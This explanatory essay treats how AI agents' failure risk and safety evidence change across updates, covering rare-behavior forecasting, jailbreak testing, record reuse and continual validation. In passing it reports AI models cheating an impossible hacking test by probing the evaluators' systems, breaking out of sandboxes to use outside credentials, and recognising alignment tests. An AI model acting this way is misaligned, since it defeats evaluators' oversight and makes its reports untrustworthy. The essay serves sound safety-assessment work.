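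In another case that AISI describes, a configuration error had made a hacking test impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Unplanned tasks with missing files or contradictory instructions will also turn up in use, and such a demand type may have a much higher q_i than those in the tests.

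A model can become more capable without any change to its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic's account of Claude Code says that a model's output generally improves the longer it thinks. An April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduces as the company's most capable model up to then, shows a similar effect on dangerous abilities. *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's chapter on cybersecurity, reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done so. Its performance was still rising with the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the testers allowed it, so the results are a lower bound on its ability. An operator who allows more tokens may therefore be running a more capable system than the one tested.

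The model failed, however, on a simulated network of industrial control systems, the kind of equipment that runs a power grid, and it found no new weaknesses in a sandbox with up-to-date software. These tests also had a fixed token allowance, so the model might have succeeded with more tokens.

New tools also bring new types of demand. Suppose the grid agent gets control of the power lines to a neighboring country, one step in 2,000 now involves them, and each of those steps fails with probability 10^-5. This adds 5 × 10^-9 to p, which was 2 × 10^-9. Even if the new lines halved the failure probability of every other step, p would still be three times what it was.

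Scaffolding can also add steps. If the agent now makes ten tool calls to prepare each instruction, and each call can fail with the old per-step probability of 2 × 10^-9, the risk over a million instructions rises from 0.2% to 2%.

Safeguards work in the opposite direction by lowering h_i. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and everyone can use it. Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has approved. For a risk budget, they are two versions with different q_i and different demand profiles, because people apply for Mythos to work on the sensitive subjects. Evidence about one would need adjusting for both differences before it was much use for assessing the other.

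### Users and rare requests

Users can change the demand profile without anyone planning it. One of OpenAI's main lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in these conversations than in a request for a recipe. The share of dangerous demands had therefore grown before the update raised their failure probability, and the two increases multiplied.

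A small test may contain no dangerous requests even if a large deployment will contain many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behavior in the large deployment from the small test. Because a language model can answer the same query differently each time, they estimate the *elicitation probability* of every test query, which is the chance that an answer to that exact query shows the unwanted behavior. This is q_i when each query is its own type. It is more informative than a single answer, because a query that produced a harmless answer once may still have one chance in a thousand of producing a harmful one.

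The forecast focuses on the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n when n is large. The researchers fit this power law to the ten worst queries in the test and extend it to larger n. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. Then −log Q(n), in base 10, has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold, one query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have one above about 1.7%.

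To get the total risk, the researchers multiply together each query's chance of not producing the unwanted behavior and subtract the product from 1, as for lifetime risk. They found that this total can be high even when no single query is very risky.

They tried the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell-shaped curve to all the queries instead of extrapolating from the worst ones, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time. For the total risk, the average error with 1,000 test queries was a factor of about 20 (1.3 powers of ten). That is impressive for events that the test may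 never have produced, but it is too coarse for a tight budget, since a forecast of 0.05% would be compatible with a true risk of 1%.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their predictions of how likely the worst prompt was to produce the bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. They caution that a model might behave differently in more open-ended situations.

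The method assumes that test queries and queries in use come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold, and that people may use a model in new settings because it has gained new capabilities. The demand profile can then depend on the version. If an update makes the grid agent noticeably better in storms, operators who used to take over in bad weather may leave it switched on, which raises the share of risky steps.

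The largest deployments in the experiments were up to three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. The researchers expect the pattern to extend to billions of queries, which is a short extension of the line on a logarithmic graph. But a prediction from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and a rare type of query that behaves differently from the rest could be absent from every 1,000-query test.

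### Attackers

An attacker looks for the demand type with the highest q_i and sends nothing else. If a share s of all steps comes from attackers who know which type this is, then

p = (1 − s) × (average q_i for ordinary users) + s × (highest q_i)

In the grid example, the ordinary average is 2 × 10^-9 and the highest q_i is 10^-6. p doubles if attackers account for one step in 500, and is six times as high if they account for one in 100. Attackers can also keep trying. At 10^-6 per attempt, they need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success. One grid agent would take almost seven years to handle that many, but a popular chatbot would take very little time.

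These figures are for an attacker who can only choose among known attack types and repeat them. Real attackers study how a system responds and change their approach, and defenses that stop a fixed list of known attacks generally do worse against them. AISI's expert testers adapt in this way. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, says that every system they had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The defenses had still improved, because the time the testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

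The testers measured the effort of finding a way in, so their result doesn't show that the failure probability fell by a factor of 40. Once someone has found a general method, they can reuse it with little effort and pass it on to others. The failure probability of every copy of that version therefore jumps on the day of the discovery, even though nobody has updated anything. A delay of several hours helps if it discourages casual attackers or gives the operator time to notice them, but it would hardly deter a determined group that wants to black out a region.

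Developers can search for failures in the same way before they release a version. According to Jones and colleagues, such searches can overestimate risk by finding failures so rare that ordinary use would never produce them, or underestimate it by missing failures because developers looked in the wrong place. Finding a failure therefore provides a lot of information about the highest q_i but little about the average. Finding none gives limited reassurance, because the next attacker may be more skilled or have a better model to help.

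A budget that includes attackers needs explicit assumptions about them, such as how many there are, what access they have and how hard they will try. Without these assumptions, the failure probability p has no single value.

### Tests that the model may recognize

Most estimates of the q_i come from tests, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. For example, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports November 2026 results from tests in which Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

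The behavior became almost 13 times rarer in this test, which is good evidence that something about the model changed. But the scenarios tempt the model on purpose, so they bear on the q_i for only one unusual type of demand. The effect on p depends on how often such temptations arise in use. If people give the new model 13 times as many tasks of this kind, they cancel the improvement. Also, most uses of a stray password would not cause a disaster, so 3.1% is closer to an a_i than to a q_i.

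The model may also have known it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a separate UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than its other recent models, and said this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict.

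Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of test scenarios in which the model suspects a test, r_1 its rate of misbehavior when it does, and r_0 its rate when it does not. The test measures

s r_1 + (1 − s) r_0

If the model were never suspicious, the measured 3.1% would equal r_0, the rate that matters most for ordinary use. If the 96% suspicion rate had applied to the sandbox test, the measurement would be compatible with any r_0 from zero to about 78%. The upper limit assumes that the model never misbehaved when it was suspicious, so all the misbehavior came from the remaining 4% of scenarios, which gives an r_0 of 3.1/4.

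That is only a bound, and there is no evidence that the true rate is close to it. The two figures come from different tests by different organizations, and the 96% refers to a pre-release version. A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without being sure of it, and it may behave well for the same reasons whether or not it suspects one. Suspicion could even raise the rate, if the model is less careful when it thinks nothing is real. It would help to compare runs of the same test in which the model does and doesn't suspect a test. But if it doesn't in only 4% of runs, a test of 1,000 scenarios has 40 such runs, and these may differ from the others in ways unrelated to suspicion.

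A fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore easier to interpret if the model was about equally suspicious both times. If the new version was more suspicious, some or all of the fall could come from it recognizing tests better. The budget's ledger could then record a lower p for the new version even though r_0 had stayed the same.

Developers can avoid artificial scenarios by measuring what happens in real use. Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that their purpose was to finish the user's task. It found no long-term deception. These measurements reflect the true demand profile, at least for the period and users monitored. However, automatic monitors miss some cases, which is why AISI described its results as lower bounds when it used one to count attempts at cheating.

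In tests described in the same Anthropic report, however, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and an outside partner saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it should not have accessed. The failure rate in everyday use can be low even if q_i is high for situations that rarely arise there. Monitoring is also much better at measuring frequent lapses than rare disasters. At a failure probability of 10^-8 per step, an agent would have to run for about 300 million steps before we would expect three failures, and each version of the grid agent runs for 8,000.

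## How much a safe record counts after a change

Each version of the grid agent runs for only 8,000 steps, but after nine and a half years its developer has a record of a million steps without a blackout. Almost all of those steps belong to versions that no longer run. If the old steps don't count, 8,000 clean steps show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 4 × 10^-4, and at that rate one copy would cause about 40 blackouts a year. If all million steps count, the limit falls to 3 × 10^-6, which is still 300 times the 10^-8 that the budget allows. So the developer needs both the old record and some other kind of evidence.

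### Starting again or carrying the record over

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a manufacturer cite past operation as evidence only if both the system and its conditions of use are identical. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) similarly warns that after an update to a self-driving car's software or decision model, earlier miles may no longer indicate safety. Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that the standard is too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is only somewhat less relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less.

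Engineers often carry a system's safety record over after a change. They argue that a component is "proven in use", that a new railway system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, or, for US medical devices, that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao point out in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) that none of these frameworks specifies how much weight such a judgment should get relative to new evidence. Assessors therefore tend to use all of the old record or none of it.

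Restarting the count after a change discards past failures as well as successes, so it can be less cautious than keeping the full record. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, illustrate this with a result that Littlewood and Wright published in 1997. Suppose an assessor initially considers every failure probability equally likely and wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands. The program must first handle 4,602 demands without failing. If it fails once during this test and the developers fix the fault, the assessor could start a new count and require another 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor instead keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the fix changed nothing, the test must cover 9,229 demands in total, with no further failures. This always requires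 more further testing than a new count, wherever in the original test the failure occurred.

The comparison depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. With one of Salako and Muhammad's more pessimistic starting beliefs, the two totals are 46,861 and 52,320 demands, so keeping the failure in the record is stricter only if it happened within roughly the first 5,500 demands.

### The driving-miles calculation

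Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the best-known estimate of how much failure-free operation a safety claim needs, by calculating how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate were that high, the chance of n miles without a death would be (1 − 1.09 × 10^-8)^n, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is at least as safe as the average driver. On the strict view, any change to the software resets the mileage count to zero.

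The average for human drivers is also a rather low standard. Strigini (2021) notes that it includes drunk drivers, and that some people want self-driving cars to be 10 to 100 times safer, which would multiply the mileage needed by the same factor.

The calculation ignores everything the engineers knew before the first mile. An assessor can include that knowledge through Bayesian inference, by expressing prior beliefs about p as a probability distribution and using the record to update them. But few engineers could defend a complete distribution. They might be able to defend the statement "we are 90% sure that p is below 10^-10", based on how well similar projects turned out, but not the exact shape of the curve on either side of that figure. An assessor who picks a mathematically convenient shape from a textbook may add optimism that no evidence supports.

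*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the result from the worst one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a version for road testing. Take a required limit of 10^-8, a 90% prior confidence that p is at most 10^-10, and no other beliefs. The worst prior then puts

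- the 90% at exactly 10^-10, the highest value allowed, because this makes a clean record slightly less likely for a good system;
- the other 10% just above 10^-8, because a system that barely misses the limit is the hardest to expose.

The odds that the system is good start at 9 to 1. After n runs without a failure they are

9 × [(1 − 10^-10) / (1 − 10^-8)]^n

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the formula gives those odds at n = 75.5 million runs. With the more exact American figure of 1.09 × 10^-8, the answer is 69 million, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

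Most of that saving comes from the prior. With a prior confidence of 50% instead of 90%, the same formula requires 297 million runs, nearly as many as the classical calculation. With 95%, it requires none, because the assessor was already confident enough. Even the reduced requirement of 75.5 million steps would take one copy of the grid agent more than 700 years. The method does, however, offer a way to count the steps of an earlier version.

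### Confidence in improvement

Salako and colleagues add one more belief to the prior, the *confidence in improvement*, which is the probability φ that the new version, B, has a failure probability no higher than that of the old version, A. If φ is high, a clean record for A is indirect evidence about B. They examine several kinds of evidence for φ and how each could mislead.

If B is a bug fix, meaning A with some known faults removed, it should fail less often, but fixes sometimes introduce new faults. The doubt, 1 − φ, should reflect how often fixes in systems of similar complexity have made things worse. Even a fix that adds no faults may improve safety only slightly. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of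 which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many of these may improve safety less than removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

Adding an independent safety monitor gives stronger grounds for believing that B is no worse than A. If the monitor can only step in to make things safe, B fails only in situations where A would also have failed, however reliable A was. Still, engineers have occasionally added a safety device that raised the overall risk. For example, a monitor that blocks drastic instructions from the grid agent might block an emergency disconnection that would have saved the rest of the network.

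A harsher test environment, such as one with unusually frequent storms, can also serve as "A", provided the testers simulated the storms correctly and chose the right conditions to exaggerate.

A safe record probably counts least when system B completely replaces system A and is built to the same specification by better methods. Better methods produce better systems on average, but B may still be worse than A if B turned out unusually badly or A unusually well. Retraining a model or swapping it for another seems closest to this case. The swap from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Haiku 3.5 shows that doubt about whether the replacement is better can be justified.

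Salako and colleagues recommend taking φ from the history of similar changes. To be 95% confident that fewer than one update in 20 does harm, a developer needs 59 harmless updates in a row, which takes the grid agent four and a half years. Since 8,000 steps are too few to reveal a change in the rate of a rare failure, the developer would have to judge past updates by more frequent, minor errors and hope that their rate rises and falls with that of the rare failures.

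In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao calculate how much a safe winter record counts for an autonomous car about to start driving in summer, when difficult scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. Based on this change, they set φ at 90%. The required limit is one failure in 1,000 scenarios, and they are 80% confident beforehand that the car is ten times better than that. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, so each old scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a new one, even though the car is unchanged and conditions have become easier.

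### How more success can lower confidence

Confidence in improvement has an odd consequence. Keep the earlier numbers, with a limit of 10^-8 and 90% prior confidence that each version is at 10^-10 or better, and set φ at 95%. Salako and colleagues also assume that no version can be better than 10^-15. Their formula gives the following worst-case results:

| Failure-free runs of the old version | Confidence in the new version before it runs | Clean runs the new version needs to reach 95% |
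|---|---|---|
| Old record ignored | 90% | 75.5 million |
| 1 | 89.5% | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 92.0% | 51 million |
| 460 million | 94.1% | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 86.2% | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 0.08% | 1 billion |

Each success of the old version raises confidence in the new one until the old record reaches 460 million runs. The old record can cut the testing the new version needs from 75.5 million runs to as few as 17 million. Beyond 460 million runs, each further success of the old version lowers confidence in the new one. Under two other ways of stating the beliefs, this turning point comes at 475 million and 529 million runs.

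Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain why. The worst prior for this example consists of four possibilities:

| Prior probability | Old version's p | New version's p |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10^-10 | 10^-10 |
| 5% | just above 10^-8 | just above 10^-8 |
| 5% | 1 (it always fails) | 10^-10 |
| 5% | 10^-15 | just above 10^-8 |

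A single success rules out an old version that always fails. The new version would have been good in that case, so confidence in it drops slightly, from 90% to 89.5%. Over the next few hundred million clean runs, it becomes increasingly unlikely that both versions miss the limit, so confidence rises. After that, the record only helps distinguish an old version with a failure probability of 10^-10 from one at 10^-15. The first has a 37% chance of completing 10 billion runs without a failure, while the second is almost certain to. A clean record that long therefore favours the case where the old version is nearly perfect and the new one isn't good enough.

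The stated beliefs allow a superb old version, A, to make a poor new version, B, more probable. A φ of 95% means that B is no worse than A in 95% of all cases taken together, and the exceptions may all be cases in which A is excellent. Nobody is likely to believe that A's excellence counts against B, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object. They treat an absurd worst case as a warning that the assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports.

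The missing premise is what Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call *unconditional improvement*. It says that B is no worse than A with probability φ *whatever A's true failure probability is*. With this premise, confidence in their example never falls as the old record grows. For a very long old record and n clean runs of the new version, worst-case confidence approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

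where ε is the 10^-10 that the engineers aimed for and p is the required limit of 10^-8. This is the formula for a single version with φ in place of the prior confidence of 90%. So even an endless record for the old version is worth no more than raising the prior confidence in the new one from 90% to φ. If φ is 95% and the regulator asks for 95%, the new version could in theory enter service without any trial runs. If the regulator asks for 99%, the new version has to earn the rest itself.

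An added safety monitor or a redesign that careful analysis shows to be safer may justify the premise. Knowing that systems of B's type are usually better than systems of A's type doesn't justify it, because that knowledge describes two populations, not the two particular systems. After retraining a model from scratch, a developer has about that much knowledge and no more.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, even for a single unchanged version, an assessor who cannot rule out correlation between runs must, in the worst case, lose confidence as the clean record becomes very long. An unreliable system would also produce such a record if its successes came in long streaks.

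### The confidence horizon

The methods so far are meant to bound p itself. Bishop and colleagues propose the more modest question of how much longer a system with a safe record of a given length can run before the chance of a failure exceeds an accepted level. They call the answer the *confidence horizon*.

The calculation needs only one prior belief, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, so that p is exactly zero. Suppose this is 92%. In the remaining 8% of cases p could be anything, and the method again assumes the value that makes the risk of future failure highest. A very dangerous fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a very mild one will probably not cause one later. The worst case is therefore a fault in between, which causes a failure on average once in about 2.7 times the length of the record. Such a fault had a 69% chance of causing no failure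 so far, so the safe record lowers the probability that it exists from 8% to 5.7%. If it does exist, it has an 84% chance of causing a failure in the next five record lengths. The overall risk over that period is about 4.8%, so a safe record supports further operation for about five times its own length at 95% confidence.

The 8,000-step record of one version of the grid agent would support 40,000 further steps, which would take one copy 20 weeks or ten copies two weeks. Growth in deployment therefore shortens the time until the horizon is reached. If a manufacturer adds the same number of vehicles every month, the fleet's total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the present total then takes √6, or 2.45, times as long as reaching the present total did, so the horizon is 1.45 times the time elapsed so far, instead of five times with a fleet of constant size.

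Bishop and colleagues use this to plan a rollout. In one example, five driverless vehicles in a restricted site run for two years without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600 vehicle-months of operation. This gives the same five vehicles a horizon of ten years, but if the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to about ten months. It then grows again as the larger fleet builds up its own record. If ten months is too short, the operator can add three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, which keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months.

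The result depends heavily on the prior. To be 95% confident of no failure over a future period as long as the record, the assessor must begin with 82% confidence that the system is fault-free. For a period a hundred times as long, the assessor must begin with 95% confidence, so the record adds almost nothing. The grid agent's 1% budget requires 99% confidence of no failure, and reaching that over a period five times as long as the record takes a prior of 98%.

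Few people would be 98% sure that a large neural network has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think that belief is plausible for simple safety monitors in a mine or a factory, but not for the control software of cars on public roads. For complex systems, they suggest replacing "p is zero" with "p is below some very small bound". The horizon then works for a while, but confidence can never rise above what the bound allows. If the bound is 10^-3, developers using the method must still assume that the system fails once in a thousand demands, even after a billion demands without a failure, unless they have other evidence. The basic method also breaks down at the first mishap, because confidence drops to zero.

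It also applies only between upgrades. Bishop and colleagues allow an exception if the developer can convincingly show that a change did not reduce safety. The assessor could then treat the old version's record as the new one's, and any error would be pessimistic. This exception depends on how sure anyone can be of an improvement. As of 2022, Bishop and colleagues had not yet combined the two methods.

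### Koopman's objection to phased releases

Companies often release an update to a few vehicles, wait, and then extend it to more. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, rejects this as a safety argument. According to the abstract of the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), building confidence purely from accident-free operation exposes other road users to undue risk. Koopman makes the same criticism of phased updates and of "probably perfect" arguments, the kind the confidence horizon relies on. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman adds that "safety testing" without a driver is itself unsafe, and that no bootstrapping scheme will fix this.

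*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, a later paper by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, supports part of the objection. In its example, assessors are 99% sure that a system's failure probability is 10^-9, but it could be as high as 10^-3 if they are wrong. The risk at the next demand may then be about 10^-5, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt, so reducing the claim to 10^-12 would make almost no difference. Safe operation reduces the doubt only slowly. An assessor with 80% confidence in a claim of 10^-5 needs 1,000 accident-free demands before putting the risk below 10^-4. The people near the system during those demands bear the highest risk, and an update that creates new doubt puts others in the same position.

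A defender of phased releases could reply that the confidence horizon only measures how much risk the operator is taking in the early period, so that a regulator can refuse it, and does not make that period safe. The prior confidence also has to come from design reviews, simulation and testing before the first public mile. This is close to Koopman's alternative of bootstrapping on the *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe, instead of on test mileage. Bishop and colleagues likewise want developers to keep adding verification and simulation results while the fleet grows.

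The reply's mathematics seems right, but the prior is open to abuse. A company under pressure to launch could easily claim a prior of 92%, which outsiders would struggle to check and a clean record from a small fleet would do little to correct. Even an honest 95% horizon allows up to a one in 20 chance of a serious failure, five times the grid agent's whole lifetime budget. Phasing limits how many vehicles or regions run a faulty version before the fault shows, but the failure that reveals it may still harm someone.

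Delaying deployment can also cause harm. Strigini cites an estimate by Kalra and Groves that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are 90% safer. Strigini adds that the public may dislike shifting the risk onto different people who cannot control it. The argument for starting early is weaker for the grid agent if human operators already keep blackouts very rare. Its developer could also have an operator approve each instruction from a new version at first, much as a safety driver supervises a test car.

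### Several changes in a row

All these methods for reusing evidence deal with a single change from A to B, but the grid agent gets 13 updates a year. If each update independently has a 95% chance of leaving the agent no worse than before, the chance that none of the 13 makes it worse is 51%. This slightly understates the chance that the final version is no worse than the first, since a later improvement can make up for an earlier mistake, but confidence in improvement still falls quickly over a chain of updates. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues described using experience gathered over several changes as a more general, unsolved problem. They also noted that developers make some changes to improve performance, which gives no reason to expect more safety. In August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao still listed software updates as future work.

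Assessing a chain of versions also takes better records than most operators keep. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by braking for no reason or by missing a real hazard. If the log records only that the monitor failed, even a cautious assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They describe a log that would avoid this by recording the software version, the conditions and the monitor's input for every decision. Working out the correct decision can still be difficult, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake.

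Two surveys of self-improving robots offer practical rules for this problem. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which version of each component every safety check covered, and marking the check as stale when that component changes. If the grid agent got a new weather tool, the checks that depended on the old forecasts would become stale, but a test of the switch interlock would still count. The survey also advises rerunning old test cases on each new version, because a version can do better on average and still fail in situations that the previous one handled correctly. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) suggests running an unchanged system alongside the updated one, in both stable and changing conditions, to separate the effect of the update from the effect of the environment. For the grid agent, this would show whether a rise in minor errors after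 an autumn update came from the new version or from the weather.

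## Certifying a long series of updates

If an old record counts for little after a change, the developer can test every new version from scratch and release it only if it passes. Over a long series of updates, this policy can fail even when each approval looks sound. Some bad versions pass by luck, and each update is another chance for this to happen. If the developer reuses the same tests, the versions become good at those tests but perhaps not at anything else. If each version can pass while being slightly worse than the one before, the small losses can add up to a large one.

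### Bad versions that pass by luck

If a version's failure rate is above the required bound, a test at 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of passing it. Passing such a version is a certificate error. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of updates, as does the chance of a dangerous version. In the worst case, every proposed update is above the bound and passes as often as the test allows. Sun and colleagues calculate that the chance of an error then exceeds one half after 14 updates at 95% confidence and after 139 at 99.5%. The grid agent gets its 14th update after about 13 months.

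Few developers would propose only dangerous updates. If 2% of updates are dangerous, as in the earlier example, the probability that a given update is dangerous and still passes is 0.1%. The chance that this happens at least once in 123 updates is about 12%. But nobody knows what share of proposals are dangerous, and that share may rise if a program generates hundreds of candidates and submits whichever scores best, so a guarantee is more useful if it holds even when every proposal is dangerous.

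### An allowance that shrinks with each update

Sun and colleagues provide such a guarantee with a method they call *continual validation*. They set a total allowance δ for certificate errors over the whole series and divide it by a spending schedule. Update number r gets the share

δ_r = 6(δ − δ_0) / (π² r²)

Here δ_0 is a small part of the allowance, reserved for errors about a fixed reference version used for comparison. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ⋯ equals π²/6, the shares never add up to more than δ − δ_0, however many updates there are. The first update gets 61% of that amount, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%.

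For each update, the developer freezes the new version, including its model, prompts, tools and code. The validator (the person or program in charge of testing) generates new random test cases only after this freeze. It uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the version's error rate in each listed scenario, at confidence 1 − δ_r. The new version enters service only if all these limits are low enough; otherwise the old version stays in service.

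To prove this, let A_r be the event that version r is bad and passes. Whether the version is bad is settled at the freeze, and the test cases are independent of everything that happened before, so A_r has probability at most δ_r whatever the history. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is δ − δ_0. Adding δ_0 for a possible error about the reference version gives δ. The proof holds whether the updates come from an engineer, the AI itself or someone trying to get a bad version approved, because it makes no assumption about who proposes them.

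Rejected versions use up their shares too. If only approved versions did, a developer could keep resubmitting a bad version at the same confidence level until it passed by chance. The developer doesn't need to divide δ_r among the scenarios on the list, because a bad version exceeds the limit in at least one scenario and would have to pass in that scenario by chance, which has a probability of at most δ_r.

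Later updates need longer tests because their shares are smaller. The required length grows slowly, with log(1/δ_r), which is 2 log r plus a constant. In one case that Sun and colleagues work out, the first update needs 1,414 simulated datasets per scenario and the thousandth needs 4,050.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, points out that if the risk allowance keeps shrinking and the test scores of safe and unsafe updates overlap, the gate will eventually reject almost everything. For a million updates, with error probabilities that add up to 1, the best such gate approves the equivalent of about 87 good updates, while a gate that can verify each update approves about 500,000. This calculation uses the same overlap for every update, but a longer test reduces the overlap. Sun and colleagues prove that versions clearly below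 the error limit keep passing with high probability if the tests grow as described. A version exactly at the limit will almost always fail, however long the test, so developers have to aim for an error rate below the limit.

### Related guarantees for AI-proposed changes

Other researchers also add error probabilities in this way. *SGM* does so for the claim that every edit a program accepts is an improvement, and counts only the edits that reach a formal confirmation test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) divides the allowance in proportion to 1/(k log²(k + 1)), which shrinks more slowly than 1/k². It also makes the test stricter to account for changes that an edit causes in the agent's surroundings, such as operators leaving an improved grid agent switched on during storms.

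*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) proves a lifetime theorem for the rules that a monitoring program checks. A hospital's rule might say that a nurse must respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a certain time. When conditions change, an AI proposes a new rule, and a separate program tests it on events that occur after the proposal. Lanotte halves the error allowance with each new rule, so the probability of ever activating an unsupported rule is at most δ, whichever AI proposes the rules.

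This theorem allows only one candidate for each active rule, so a candidate that never passes can block all further change. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every attempt against the risk budget. Lanotte's certificate also covers only the events in the test sample, and extending it to later events requires assuming that conditions stay the same. Sun and colleagues cover later decisions, but they assume from the start that simulated and real data follow the same distribution.

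Lanotte's simulations also show that checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look good can weaken a test without the tester noticing. For a rule with a true success rate of 89.9% and a requirement of 90%, an ordinary test used this way approved the rule in 190 of 1,000 runs. Methods that allow for repeated checking approved it in none, but they need more data. For a rule with a 98% success rate, the ordinary test typically took 54 results, a corrected exact test 240, and Lanotte's more general method 1,461.

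The other is to test only an average. In a simulated hospital with 30,000 alarms, an AI-proposed rule gave staff more time to respond. They responded in time to 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. A test of the overall rate approved the rule after 3,321 alarms, whereas a test that also required 90% success on critical alarms never approved it. In 27 of 100 simulated histories with repeated revisions, the overall test approved a rule while success on critical cases was below the requirement, which the stricter test never did. Critical cases take a long time to collect. Lanotte's method needs 928 of them without a failure, which means waiting for about 92,800 alarms if 1% are critical. Storms fill 0.1% of the grid agent's time, so collecting as many storm cases would take ten times as long.

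### Two experiments with continual validation

Sun and colleagues tested their method on AI analysts that use statistical tests to decide questions. In both experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The researchers ran each approval policy 20 times. They wanted a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every decision and allowed a lifetime total of 0.5% for certificate errors. To leave room for those errors, they required each version's false-positive rate to stay below 4.52%.

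One analyst judged whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug. The other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app, based on a 14-day user trial. A false positive means accepting a drug that is not equivalent or launching a feature that does not increase purchases.

| Approval policy | Runs with a version above 5%, drug analyst | Runs with a version above 5%, app analyst |
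|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 60% |
| Approve if the analyst finds more true effects | 100% | 95% |
| Test on a fixed benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Choose from a list tested in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

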